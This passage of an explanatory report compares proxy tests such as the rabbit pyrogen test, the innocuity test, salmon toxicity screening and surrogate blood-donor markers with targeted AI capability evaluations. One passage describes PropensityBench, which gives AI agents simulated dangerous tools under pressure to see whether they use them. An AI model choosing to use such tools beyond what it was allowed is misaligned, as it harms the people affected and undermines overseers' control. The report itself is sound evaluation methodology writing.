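# Evaluating safety when the hazard is unidentified: what proxy tests and capability tests can and cannot show

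## What is an unidentified hazard, and what kinds of test can be run against it?

When a rabbit runs a fever after an injection of a drug, the fever shows that something in the drug is harmful but doesn't identify it. The standard laboratory test for endotoxin, a toxin from the outer membrane of certain bacteria, shows only whether endotoxin is present. *Comparative profiling of selected pattern recognition receptor (PRR) pathways reveals functional heterogeneity* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast. A rabbit can react to any contaminant its body can sense, whereas the endotoxin test relies on the clotting of horseshoe crab blood, which very little besides endotoxin triggers, so it misses contamination from fungi, viruses and many other bacteria.

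Drug batches, donated blood, drinking water and AI models all reach the public after somebody has judged them safe enough. That person often does not know everything in the product that could do harm, and proxy tests and capability tests help with this problem in very different ways.

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, whether or not anyone has recognised it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) similarly defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and distinguishes it from risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Nobody can estimate a risk without some harm in mind. A hazard is unidentified when nobody has picked out the harmful agent, which is the particular thing that does the damage, such as a virus in a unit of blood, a chemical in a reservoir or a behaviour of an AI model.

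Every test has a readout, which is what the testers measure, such as a body temperature, the level of an enzyme, or the score a judge gives a model's answer. In a proxy test, the readout is harm or a sign of harm, and a positive result does not identify the agent responsible. In a targeted test, the testers name one agent or danger beforehand and choose a readout that tracks it.

The main targeted test in AI is the capability evaluation, which checks whether a system can do something dangerous that its evaluators have anticipated. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of questioning a chatbot about protocols for specific virology experiments. The evaluators choose the topics of concern before the questioning starts.

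A system's propensity is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests propensity by giving an AI agent simulated tools that confer dangerous capabilities, putting the agent under pressure, and recording whether it uses the tools. Because the tools supply the capability, the result depends on what the agent chooses. The test is still targeted, because it covers four high-risk domains chosen in advance. Testing propensity instead of capability does not by itself extend an evaluation to dangers the evaluators have not thought of.

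Two numbers describe how well any test performs. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose 40 of 1,000 blood donations carry a virus. A test that flags 30 of the 40 has a sensitivity of 75 per cent. If it also flags 96 of the 960 clean donations, its false-positive rate is 10 per cent.

Laboratory papers often use "sensitive" differently, to describe the smallest amount of a substance that a test can detect. Lim and colleagues, for example, give the endotoxin test's sensitivity as about 0.005 endotoxin units per millilitre. A test can detect very small amounts of endotoxin and still miss every harmful batch whose contaminant is something else. Calculating either number also requires knowing by other means which items are harmful, and for an unidentified hazard nobody knows that yet.

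### Three states of knowledge

How much a test can show depends on what people already know about the hazard. In the easiest case, they know which agent to look for. Testers can then use a targeted test to look for it directly, and can measure the test's sensitivity on samples known to contain it.

In other cases people have seen the harm but cannot explain it, as when doctors watched transfusion patients develop hepatitis years before anyone had identified the hepatitis C virus. Nobody can build a targeted test for an agent that hasn't been found, but because the harm is known, testers can still use a proxy test. They can look for a readout that tends to accompany the harm and check it, if only crudely, against the record of who fell ill.

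The hardest case is when nobody has imagined either the harm or its cause. A proxy test then helps only if the harm happens to change what the test measures. A rabbit's temperature may well rise in response to a fever-causing contaminant that no chemist has described, but it will not rise if the contaminant instead damages the liver over ten years without causing fever. The rabbit test is incomplete even for fever, because rabbits do not react to several bacterial components that cause fever in people.

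AI researchers call this last case an unknown threat model. A threat model is a described path by which a system could lead to a specific harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed unknown threat models among the limits of testing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might notice biological threats that humans miss. The example is speculative, but it shows why consulting more experts may not be enough, since a panel can only write down the paths its members can think of.

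Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sort risks more finely, by both whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. One category covers harms that specialists have documented but safety testers have not taken up. Their example is distribution shift, the drop in a model's performance on data unlike its training data. Machine-learning researchers have studied it at length, but safety benchmarks rarely include it.

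The history of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in raincoats and food packaging, is somewhat similar, but it also involved concealment. According to the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, toxicologists at DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public science took decades to catch up. DuPont's toxicologists had an agent and a suspected harm, while regulators at the time had neither. Calling a hazard unidentified is therefore a little misleading without saying who has not identified it, and for a decision about approval, what matters is what the people deciding know.

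### The four steps of risk assessment

By the early 1980s US agencies were deriving wildly different risk estimates from the same studies of the same chemicals, and the quarrels had reached the courts. Congress had the National Academy of Sciences look into it. The result was a 1983 report by the Academy's National Research Council, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which most people call the Red Book. Its first chapter, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, divides the work into four steps:

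1. Hazard identification: determine whether exposure to an agent can raise the incidence of a health condition such as cancer or a birth defect. The evidence may come from studies of exposed people, animal experiments, short-term laboratory tests, or a comparison of the agent's molecular structure with those of known carcinogens.
2. Dose-response assessment: work out how the incidence of the effect changes with the dose. This usually means extrapolating from high doses to low ones and from animals to people.
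3. Exposure assessment: measure or estimate how much of the agent people meet, how often and for how long.
4. Risk characterisation: combine the dose-response and exposure results into an estimate of how many people the agent will harm, together with the uncertainties from the earlier steps.

This procedure cannot begin with an unidentified hazard, because its first step, hazard identification, determines whether a given agent is harmful. The later steps also need a known agent, since assessors have to know what substance a dose refers to and what to measure in the air or food. The Red Book also lets an assessment end after hazard identification if no adverse effect is found. An assessor who examines a product's known ingredients and finds nothing wrong with any of them will therefore stop at the same point whether the product is harmless or contains an unidentified hazard.

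One way around this is to treat the whole product as the agent. The definition doesn't require a pure substance, and the Red Book discusses cigarette smoke, a mixture of many chemicals, as an exposure that multiplies the danger of asbestos. Researchers could likewise find out whether transfusion itself raises the incidence of hepatitis. This makes hazard identification possible when people have already seen the harm. It helps less with the dose-response step, because two units of blood may contain very different amounts of the virus, or none, so the volume transfused is a poor measure of the dose. If nobody has imagined the harm, investigators have no health condition to count.

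### Two senses of "proxy"

The word "proxy" has a different meaning in papers on AI than in the medical literature. In AI evaluation, a proxy task is a safe task that takes the place of a dangerous one. Evaluators testing a model for biological risk measure something intermediate instead of having it carry out an attack, such as whether the model shortens the time a person needs to draw up a plan in a hypothetical scenario. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a capability evaluation usually proceeds. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" that indicate whether it could do so, try to get the model to perform them, and trigger some response, such as withholding release, if it succeeds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses the same vocabulary.

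"Stand-in task" is a clearer name for this, and it leaves "proxy test" free for tests like the rabbit test. A proxy test can detect the effect of an agent that nobody has named, but a tester has to name a danger before designing a stand-in task for it. Someone who reads that a model has passed "proxy" evaluations might think it was screened broadly for harm, when it only failed at safe tasks that stood in for a few listed dangers.

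In both cases, the reasoning from a clean result is that the harm would have shown up in the readout if it had been there. For stand-in tasks, Barnett and Thiergart explain that success at the stand-in must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, so that failing the stand-in implies failing the dangerous task. An unanticipated route to the dangerous outcome invalidates this inference, just as an illness that causes no fever invalidates the inference from the rabbit test.

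"Proxy" is also used more loosely, for almost any safety metric. CSET calls many of the metrics in AI safety evaluations proxies for the actual risk, and the same is true of readouts generally.

### What "certify" can mean

Certifying a product as safe can mean that testers looked for harm and found none. The strength of that evidence depends on how well they searched. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that the worst behaviour found in testing an AI model is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It also distinguishes verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users or society.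 A product can pass verification and still have a hazard that nobody thought to address in the specification.

A stronger certificate limits how often harm occurs, say to fewer than one use in 100,000, at a stated level of confidence. Safety engineers use such bounds when they set target probabilities of dangerous failure for a system. Establishing these bounds requires large studies even when the agent is known. The largest animal study on record when the Red Book appeared used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1 per cent. Regulators were often concerned with smaller risks, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

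AI benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test questions or tasks, seldom come near a bound. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or solely on pass-fail proportions, which many people read as probabilities of harm. As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests of a given kind that a model fails to refuse by the share of real-world queries that are of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm accounted for about 0.05 per cent of queries and sexual content for about 5.9 per cent. The products are roughly 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 9 in 1,000 for sexual content, which differ by a factor of about 800 even though the refusal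 rates look fairly similar. (The paper prints about 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.) These products are estimates of exposure, not yet bounds, and each depends on counting the queries in a named category, which nobody can do for a harm that nobody has imagined.

Certification can also be a reasoned decision to accept whatever danger remains. The Red Book assigns such decisions to risk management, which it separates from risk assessment, because judging whether a risk is acceptable or a precaution too costly requires value judgments that experiments can't supply. When the hazard is unidentified, the decision-maker accepts a danger that nobody can describe, so the reasons for accepting it have to be based on the search and its assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart propose that AI developers publish those assumptions and justify them to outside experts,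 and that development halt if the justification is inadequate. The PFAS essay gives a reason to state the acceptance openly: when assessment and decision aren't separated, a developer's choice of evaluation method can determine the verdict in advance, and a commercial decision to take a risk then looks like a scientific finding.

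## How does a test detect harm without identifying its cause?

Fever usually starts with white blood cells. Some of these, called monocytes, have receptors that bind to fragments of bacteria, fungi and viruses. When a fragment binds, the cell releases signalling proteins such as interleukin-6 (IL-6), which lead the brain to raise the body's temperature. Pyrogens, the substances that cause fever, differ widely in chemistry, but most of them trigger this same response. One test that measures fever or IL-6 can therefore detect many pyrogens, including some that no chemist has described, but the result looks much the same whichever pyrogen was present.

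Other proxy tests also rely on many causes producing the same effect. Guinea pigs lose weight and fish die for many reasons, so a laboratory can detect a poison without identifying it by weighing guinea pigs or counting dead fish. Vaccine makers have similarly injected samples into animals to look for stray viruses. Each test depends on the animal being vulnerable to the same agents as people.

### Testing injections for fever

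Early in the twentieth century, patients injected with Salvarsan, the first effective drug for syphilis, developed fevers. In 1911 a physician traced the fevers to contaminated distilled water, and researchers developed the first rabbit test a year later. Hartung (2015) recounts this history in *The Human Whole Blood Pyrogen Test*. He co-invented a rival test that uses human blood and discloses that he earns licence fees from it.

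In the rabbit pyrogen test, a technician injects the product into a vein of at least three rabbits and tracks their temperature for three hours. *Validation of the Monocyte Activation Test* (Burgmaier, van den Berg and colleagues, 2025) reports that if any rabbit's temperature rises by 0.6 °C or more, the laboratory must test further animals, up to twelve in all, before it can pass or fail the batch. Pharmacopoeias, the official books of drug standards, differ on the thresholds. A regulation from the FDA, the US drug regulator, required a dose of at least 3 millilitres per kilogram of rabbit. Relative to body weight, the dose also had to be at least as large as the largest recommended human dose, up to a ceiling of 10 millilitres per kilogram. The regulation exempted vaccines, among other products. Some vaccines contain bacterial material that causes fever anyway, so a fever would be weak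 evidence of contamination.

The rabbit test is not especially accurate even for endotoxin, the pyrogen rabbits detect best. BioProcess International's *Detecting the Broad Spectrum of Pyrogens* cites a study of 171 rabbits that put the test's sensitivity at 88 per cent and its false-positive rate at 42 per cent. The article also describes an analysis in which the test could not accurately detect pyrogens added to human albumin, a blood protein.

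The rabbit test misses some components of Gram-positive bacteria, a large group that has no endotoxin. Hartung blames this for a century of lopsided research, with more than 60,000 papers on endotoxin and only a few thousand on its Gram-positive counterparts. Endotoxin probably also drew more research because it is potent and easy to measure. But when a proxy test doesn't react to a class of contaminants, researchers have less reason to study that class, and the gap in research can last a long time.

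By 2015 the horseshoe crab test, known as LAL after the crab blood extract it uses, made up more than 90 per cent of pyrogen testing. Technicians mix the extract with the product and look for clotting or a related colour change. The batch passes if its endotoxin is below the limit for that product. LAL costs roughly a tenth as much as the rabbit test and is fast enough to use during production, when manufacturers can still correct a problem.

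The LAL test measures endotoxin, not the capacity to cause fever, as American Pharmaceutical Review's *Advanced Pyrogen Testing* points out. It misses other pyrogens, and it can fail a harmless product because the horseshoe crab extract it uses also reacts to glucans, carbohydrates that can leach from the cellulose filters used in drug manufacture.

### Replacing the rabbit with human cells

The monocyte activation test uses human blood cells instead of an animal and measures an earlier step of the fever response. Analysts keep a small amount of the product in a dish with the cells at body temperature for about 18 hours, then measure how much IL-6 the cells have released. They compare this with the response to known amounts of endotoxin. In one example from Burgmaier and colleagues, the product's limit was 2.5 endotoxin units per millilitre and the test could detect 0.05, so analysts could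 dilute the product 50 times and still detect contamination at the limit. The batch passes if the diluted sample gives no more signal than the 0.05-unit standard.

Some products interfere with the cells used in the test, which could hide a contaminant. To check for this, analysts add a known pyrogen to some samples, and the test must recover between half and twice the amount added. Burgmaier and colleagues note that even when everything works, the test can only detect pyrogens as a whole and can't identify the cause.

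The early evidence for the method was much narrower than its intended use. ICCVAM (2008), the US government committee that evaluates alternatives to animal tests, reviewed five versions of the test and two modifications. Laboratories had added known amounts of endotoxin to ten injectable drugs. Sensitivity ranged from 73 to 99 per cent and the false-positive rate from 3 to 23 per cent. Nobody had run the rabbit test on the same samples, and ICCVAM concluded that the data did not support using the method to detect pyrogens other than endotoxin.

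ICCVAM also warned users that substances other than endotoxin might activate the cells and give a false positive. That warning is reasonable for someone who wants a substitute for LAL, but the main attraction of monocytes is that they react to other substances. A positive result that would be an error in a targeted test can be a success in a proxy test, so a false-positive rate means little until the testers have decided what they are looking for.

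By 2025 Burgmaier and colleagues, most of whom work for Roche or a laboratory company, had better data on other pyrogens. At the FDA's request, they exposed human cells to these pyrogens at or below the concentrations that had caused fever in published rabbit studies. The cells responded to two components of bacterial cell walls, lipoteichoic acid and peptidoglycan, at less than a tenth and less than a fifth of the rabbit concentrations, and to zymosan, a yeast preparation, at less than a ninth.

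Traces of endotoxin in the commercial preparations may explain part of this, particularly for zymosan. Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the two bacterial components, because the team's own endotoxin-free versions also activated the cells at low concentrations. The larger weakness is that the rabbits and the cells never received the same samples. Side-by-side testing is also rare for medical devices. *Assessment of Pyrogenic Response of Medical Devices and Biomaterials*, a systematic review, found only three studies that compared the rabbit, LAL and monocyte tests on them. The FDA accepted the new test for the product in question. The data make it likely that human cells are at least as good as rabbits at detecting the substances on the list, but they can't show whether either test would detect a pyrogen that wasn't on it.

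What a test detects also depends on which cells a laboratory uses. Many laboratories replace fresh blood cells with cell lines, which can be grown indefinitely and don't vary from donor to donor. Lim and colleagues exposed blood cells and three cell lines to ten pyrogens. Flagellin, a protein from the tails of bacteria, made the blood cells release up to 3,500 picograms of IL-6 per millilitre, whereas two of the cell lines released less than 5. HL-60, the line that responded best to endotoxin, was the worst of the three at detecting two bacterial lipopeptides, but it released more IL-6 than the blood cells did in response to heat-killed staphylococci.

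A laboratory that has checked its cells only against endotoxin therefore can't correct for the difference, because it doesn't know the size or even the direction of the error for another contaminant. Blood cells were the safer choice overall, but they may also fail to detect one of the ten stimuli. The abstract reports a response to all ten, but the discussion reports a response to only nine, and the results give no detection limit for poly I:C, a synthetic imitation of viral RNA.

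Lim and colleagues also found that some pyrogens made the cell lines release other signalling proteins but no measurable IL-6. An analyst measuring only IL-6 would have passed the sample, even though the contaminant had reached a receptor.

### A fever that only rabbits had

Sometimes the rabbit test is the only one that detects a problem. *Immunoglobulin G from single plasma donor in immune globulin intravenous* (Zervos, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) describes an investigation into a sudden run of failures in batches of immunoglobulin, an antibody preparation made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. The batches gave rabbits a fever, but the endotoxin test and every other test for microbes came back negative, and the investigators found nothing wrong in the factory.

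The investigators then compared the plasma pools behind the failed batches. One donor, Donor X, had contributed to all of them. A single unit of this donor's plasma in a pool of about 4,500 units was enough to make a batch fail. The investigators purified the antibodies from the plasma and injected them into rabbits, which again developed a fever. Donor X's antibodies bound strongly to rabbit white blood cells and hardly at all to human ones. Two laboratory tests on cells were negative. The failures stopped once the manufacturer excluded Donor X.

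Zervos and colleagues call the result a false positive, and the evidence supports them, though it comes from cells rather than patients. The rabbit test still did what a proxy test is meant to do. It detected an agent that nobody had suspected and no targeted test covered, at a concentration of roughly one part in 4,500. But the agent appears to harm rabbits and not people, which the investigators could establish only by identifying it and working out what it did. An unexplained positive from a proxy test can therefore require a long investigation before a manufacturer can safely overrule it.

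### The end of the rabbit test in Europe

The European Pharmacopoeia no longer includes the rabbit test. Its publisher, the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), deleted all references to the test effective 1 July 2025 and scheduled the test's chapter for removal on 1 January 2026. The change affected 57 texts, according to EDQM slides (2025). EDQM's *PYROGENICITY* (2026), a page of common questions, describes the test as no longer official.

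No single method took its place. A new chapter requires manufacturers to choose a testing strategy and justify it with a risk assessment. According to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Endotoxin testing milestone reached with European Pharmacopoeia's animal shift*, the choice between an endotoxin test and the monocyte test depends on the risk that the product contains other pyrogens. A manufacturer who judges that risk to be low can therefore rely on the endotoxin test alone. This is sensible if the judgement is right, but the safety case then depends partly on someone's decision about which contaminants are plausible.

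The United States has moved more slowly. Its pharmacopoeia had no chapter on the monocyte test when Burgmaier and colleagues wrote, and the FDA considered proposals to use it case by case. The FDA has since revised its guidance to accommodate synthetic substitutes for crab blood, but these still test for endotoxin.

### The innocuity test

The innocuity test, which regulators also call the abnormal toxicity test or the general safety test, is about as broad as a laboratory test can be. Technicians inject the finished product into guinea pigs, mice or both and watch them for seven days. The batch passes if no animal dies, shows signs of illness or has a relevant change in weight. Lei, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Removal of the innocuity test from The International Pharmacopoeia and WHO recommendations*, date the test to the early 1900s, when makers of therapeutic serum used it to check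 products containing phenol-based preservatives. Regulators later extended it to vaccines, blood products and some antibiotics to catch toxic contaminants that nobody was specifically looking for.

The test measures general illness, so it doesn't depend on one receptor or one organ, but the harm must be fast and severe. A contaminant that causes cancer years later will pass, and so will one that affects people but not rodents. *Rapid development of analytical methods for evaluating pandemic vaccines* notes that laboratory mice are often inbred, which may limit how well they predict reactions in a varied population.

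The same article describes how some experimental vaccines have made a later infection worse. The innocuity test would miss this harm however long the technicians watched, because detecting it requires exposing the vaccinated animals to the virus, which the test never does.

The World Health Organization required the test on every final lot of vaccine in the recommendations it wrote before 1999. From 2000 it allowed manufacturers to skip the test once they had shown consistent production. In 2018 its expert committee on biological products told users to disregard the requirement in all earlier documents, and a second committee dropped the test from *The International Pharmacopoeia* the next year.

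According to Lei and colleagues, critics objected to the test's lack of specificity, poor reproducibility and doubtful scientific relevance. Protocols and pass criteria varied between countries. In 2014, Garbe and colleagues reviewed historical results and concluded that regulators should remove the test completely because nobody could draw reliable conclusions from it. The WHO committee also judged that modern manufacturing controls, including checks at intermediate stages of production, did more for safety than injecting a few rodents at the end.

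Reviewers could not work out the innocuity test's sensitivity to unidentified contaminants, because the test itself was often the only evidence of which past batches were toxic. A long series of passes could mean that the batches were clean or that the test was insensitive. Testing batches deliberately spiked with known poisons would have helped to distinguish these explanations, at least for those poisons. The historical record supports the narrower criticism that a failed test told manufacturers very little, since an animal may fall ill for reasons unrelated to the product.

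Defenders of the test saw it as a safeguard against manufacturing mistakes. Japan adopted it after one of the worst vaccine accidents on record. *System Vaccinology for the Evaluation of Influenza Vaccine Safety* recounts that around 1950, diphtheria vaccine that still contained active toxin killed 68 children and made more than 600 infants ill. Injecting guinea pigs can catch a mistake like that. But manufacturers already knew about diphtheria toxin and could test for it directly, so the accident is a better argument for testing each batch than for testing without a specific hazard in mind.

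The stronger argument for keeping the test was that nobody could vouch for the controls at some factories. WHO's assurance that the test is unnecessary depends on good manufacturing. In 2016, the expert committee cited the uneven quality of manufacturing controls among member states and let national regulators decide. A conference of drug regulators the same year recommended dropping the test as a routine requirement but keeping some capacity to perform it. India kept the test for new products until the manufacturer had shown consistent production.

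China, Japan and Russia still required the test in 2020 (Lei and colleagues, 2020). Japan had removed it for all products by March 2023, according to *Conference report WHO informal consultation on the draft WHO Guideline* (Feavers, Lei and colleagues, 2025). At that consultation, a Japanese scientist worried about giving up a related animal test, which checks that inactivated toxins do not become active again, and cited a death from such a product. Other participants asked whether this had ever happened with a batch made under modern controls, and why a test without animals would not be enough.

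### Testing whole water samples

Factory effluent and road runoff can contain thousands of chemicals, most of which have no safety limit and no routine test. Water laboratories can still detect harm by exposing animals to the water. In a typical test of effluent, technicians place young fish or water fleas in several dilutions of the sample, and others in clean water as a control. After two to four days, they count the survivors and can use the counts to estimate the LC50, the concentration that kills half the animals. Discharge permits set the pass rule. Often, a sample fails if survival at a specified dilution is lower than in the control by more than chance would explain.

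Longer versions of the test also measure growth or reproduction. None of the versions detects a chemical that causes cancer only in people who drink the water for decades, and a chemical that accumulates slowly in the food chain may have no visible effect in four days.

When a sample proves toxic, the laboratory can use the same kind of animal to find out why. The US Environmental Protection Agency's procedure begins by treating portions of the sample in different ways and retesting each one. Passing air through one portion drives off volatile chemicals. A compound called EDTA binds many metals, and thiosulfate neutralises chlorine. A resin column removes many oily organic compounds. If the water fleas survive after the EDTA treatment but not after the others, the analysts have good reason to suspect a metal.

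Analysts can then split the sample into fractions, use the proxy test to find the toxic one, and split that further. With each round, chemical analysis narrows the list of possible causes. When the analysts have identified a candidate, they add the pure chemical to clean water and check that it causes the same harm at the concentration they found in the sample. This check is important because another chemical can stay with the toxic one through every separation. Fractionation can also fail if several chemicals cause the harm together, since each may be harmless on its own.

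### How a tyre chemical killed coho salmon

For years, coho salmon returning to creeks around Seattle died within hours of heavy rain, before they could spawn. In some creeks, 40 to 90 per cent of the returning fish died. The dying fish swam in circles at the surface, gaped and lost their balance. Researchers considered warm water, low oxygen, disease and pesticides, but none explained the deaths.

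Metals and petroleum compounds were the obvious suspects because they are common in road runoff. In 2016, Spromberg and colleagues exposed coho to a laboratory mixture of these pollutants. Those fish survived, whereas coho exposed to real highway runoff died. Measuring the usual pollutants would therefore not have revealed what was killing the fish.

Chemical comparisons then pointed to tyres. Tian and colleagues soaked particles of tyre tread in water and found that the liquid killed young coho (*A ubiquitous tire rubber-derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, *Science*, 2021). The liquid contained more than 2,000 detectable chemicals. The team separated them step by step by properties such as electric charge and polarity, and exposed fish to the fractions at each stage. The toxicity stayed in one narrow fraction throughout. By the end, that fraction contained only a handful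 of detectable chemicals, dominated by one with the formula C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂.

The formula did not match any known tyre ingredient, but it resembled that of 6PPD (C₁₈H₂₄N₂), a preservative that manufacturers add to tyres worldwide. The unknown chemical had the same number of carbon and nitrogen atoms, two fewer hydrogens and two more oxygens. This suggested that 6PPD had reacted with ozone, which made sense because 6PPD protects rubber by reacting with ozone before the ozone can crack it.

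Tian and colleagues exposed 6PPD to ozone in the laboratory and obtained the same chemical, now known as 6PPD-quinone. It killed coho with the same symptoms and had an LC50 of about 0.8 micrograms per litre. Stored samples of road runoff and creek water from the US West Coast contained up to 19 micrograms per litre. The group later repeated the measurements with a purer reference standard and lowered their LC50 estimate to about 0.095 micrograms per litre, meaning the chemical was more toxic than they had first estimated.

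Each finding supports the next, and the experiment with the pure chemical rules out another, undetected chemical as the cause of the deaths. A targeted test probably could not have found 6PPD-quinone first. Nobody adds it to tyres, so it would not have appeared on a list of ingredients.

But the proxy test worked only because the researchers used coho. Chum salmon in the same creeks tolerate the runoff. Hiki and colleagues reported in 2021 that zebrafish and the water flea *Daphnia magna*, two standard laboratory species, survived the highest concentrations of 6PPD-quinone tested. Screening Seattle's runoff with those two species would not have detected this poison.

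### How far one pathway reaches

Using several species or kinds of cell would detect more harmful agents, since an agent that does not affect one may affect another. It would also produce more reactions that are irrelevant to people, like the rabbits' reaction to Donor X. A laboratory might run five independent tests, each of which flags 5 per cent of harmless batches, and reject any batch that fails at least one. It would then reject about 23 per cent of harmless batches, because the chance of passing all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Manufacturers would soon press for the removal of whichever test caused the most unexplained failures.

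Choosing a test system closer to the one at risk reduces that problem, but it can limit the kinds of harm the test detects. Human monocytes in a dish resemble a patient's monocytes more closely than a rabbit's do, but the dish contains no liver, heart or nerves, so the test can miss harm to them.

The salmon researchers could test the species that was dying, but regulators can't deliberately expose people to a suspect batch. Blood banks came closest to testing on people when they screened donors for raised liver enzymes, a sign that something was already damaging the donor's liver.

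## How well did proxy tests protect blood recipients before hepatitis C was identified?

In the early 1970s blood banks began testing donations for hepatitis B by looking for a protein from the virus's outer coat. The test prevented many infections, but some patients still developed hepatitis after a transfusion. In *Clinical and serological analysis of transfusion-associated hepatitis*, Alter and colleagues (1975) calculated that a more sensitive version of the test would still have left nine cases among their patients. Eight of the nine showed no sign of hepatitis A, hepatitis B or two other viruses that can inflame the liver, so the cause was probably an unrecognised virus.

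Before hepatitis C was identified, more than 10 per cent of transfusion patients developed an illness that doctors called non-A, non-B hepatitis, according to *Transfusion-transmitted infections* (Kim and Ko, 2024). It was often mild at first but could become chronic and permanently damage the liver. Researchers found the main cause, the hepatitis C virus, in 1988 and published the discovery in 1989. Until then, blood banks could only screen donors indirectly, using two tests called surrogate markers.

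### Two indirect signs of an infected donor

The first marker was alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells are damaged. Doctors already diagnosed hepatitis in transfusion patients by a rise in ALT, and in chronic cases the level often stayed high. Alter, Purcell and colleagues (1981) reasoned in *Donor Transaminase and Recipient Hepatitis* that some donors who carried the virus without feeling ill should have raised ALT too. ALT is an imperfect marker because alcohol and obesity also raise it, and a carrier's level may be normal on the day of the donation.

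The second marker, anti-HBc, is an antibody to the core of the hepatitis B virus. It usually lasts for life, so most people with the antibody recovered from hepatitis B long ago. Blood banks were interested in it because hepatitis B and the unknown virus seemed to spread in similar ways, and a donor who had caught one was more likely to have caught the other. Koziol, Holland and colleagues (1986) called anti-HBc a "paradoxical marker" in the title of their study.

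Anti-HBc is a proxy only in a loose sense, because it is a targeted test for past hepatitis B and does not show whether the donor's liver is damaged. Blood banks used it to find donors with a risky history. It would stop working wherever hepatitis B and hepatitis C infected different groups of people.

### What happened to the patients

*Serum Alanine Aminotransferase of Donors* (Aach, Szmuness and colleagues, 1981) reports on the largest American study of hepatitis after transfusion, which followed 1,513 patients in New York, St Louis, Houston and Los Angeles between 1974 and 1979. The investigators enrolled patients before their transfusions, mostly people awaiting planned surgery, and measured ALT in a sample from every donor. They then tested the patients' blood at up to ten visits over 40 weeks. A patient counted as a suspected case after two consecutive high ALT readings, and a panel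 ruled out other explanations such as drugs or hepatitis B.

In all, 156 patients (10 per cent) developed non-A, non-B hepatitis. Since the average patient received 3.7 units of blood, the investigators usually couldn't tell which donor was responsible. They therefore grouped patients by the highest ALT level among their donors, in international units (IU) per litre:

| Highest donor ALT | Patients | Developed non-A, non-B hepatitis |
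|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 531 | 24 (5%) |
| 15–29 | 584 | 37 (6%) |
| 30–44 | 238 | 35 (15%) |
| 45–59 | 76 | 22 (29%) |
| 60–284 | 84 | 38 (45%) |

Patients who receive more blood are more likely to get a high-ALT unit and more likely to get an infected one, so a pattern like this could appear even if ALT were useless. The 275 patients who received a single unit are the best check. Hepatitis developed in 5 of the 12 whose donor had an ALT of 45 or more, and in 14 of the other 263. If every case came from the transfused unit, a cut-off of 45 would have had a sensitivity of 26 per cent (5 of 19) and a false-positive rate of 2.7 per cent (7 of 256). With only 12 patients in the high-ALT group, the sensitivity could easily have been somewhat higher or lower.

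The source of the blood mattered about as much as its ALT level. Among patients who received only blood with an ALT below 45, 5 per cent developed hepatitis when community agencies had collected the blood from volunteers, and 23 per cent did when commercial agencies had supplied some of it from paid donors. Among patients who received a high-ALT unit from the community agencies, the rate was 28 per cent, only slightly higher than the rate for low-ALT blood that came partly from paid donors.

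Alter and colleagues ran a separate study of 283 heart-surgery patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of these, 36 developed hepatitis, and all but one case was non-A, non-B. The researchers did not withhold high-ALT blood, because nobody yet knew whether a donor's ALT level predicted hepatitis in recipients. Their cut-off was 53 IU per litre, and 52 patients received at least one unit of blood above it.

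Of the 52 patients who received at least one unit with elevated ALT, 15 developed hepatitis, accounting for 42 per cent of the 36 cases. Screening might not have prevented all 15, because these patients also received many units with normal ALT, any of which might have been infected. Alter and colleagues corrected for this using the 231 patients who received only normal-ALT blood, 9.1 per cent of whom developed hepatitis. At that rate, about 4.7 of the 52 patients would have developed hepatitis anyway. Screening might therefore have prevented the other 10.3 cases, or 29 per cent of the total, by discarding 1.6 per cent of donated units. Lowering the cut-off to 33 would have discarded more than three times as much blood for no meaningful gain.

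Koziol and colleagues later tested stored donor samples from the same hospital for anti-HBc. Of 193 patients who had received at least one positive unit, 23 (11.9 per cent) developed non-A, non-B hepatitis, compared with 12 of 288 (4.2 per cent) who had received none. With the same kind of correction, they estimated that rejecting positive donors might have prevented 43 per cent of cases while excluding 4 per cent of donors. The association held whether or not the donors' ALT was raised. Surprisingly, anti-HBc was not clearly associated with hepatitis B itself.

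Koziol and colleagues give the test a sensitivity of 66 per cent and a specificity of 62 per cent. Its false-positive rate was therefore 38 per cent, meaning that 38 per cent of the patients who stayed healthy had received at least one positive unit. This is much higher than the 4 per cent loss of donors because it counts patients, who had 13 donors on average, and many of them received a positive unit by chance.

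The two NIH studies probably shared many patients, so their results are less independent than they look. The anti-HBc study also excluded 248 of its 729 patients because some donor samples were missing, and those patients developed hepatitis about half as often as those included. Still, both markers identified riskier blood. In 1982, Cossart and colleagues in Sydney found a similar link with past hepatitis B, although only 2 per cent of their 842 heart-surgery patients developed hepatitis of any kind.

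### What a rejected donation means

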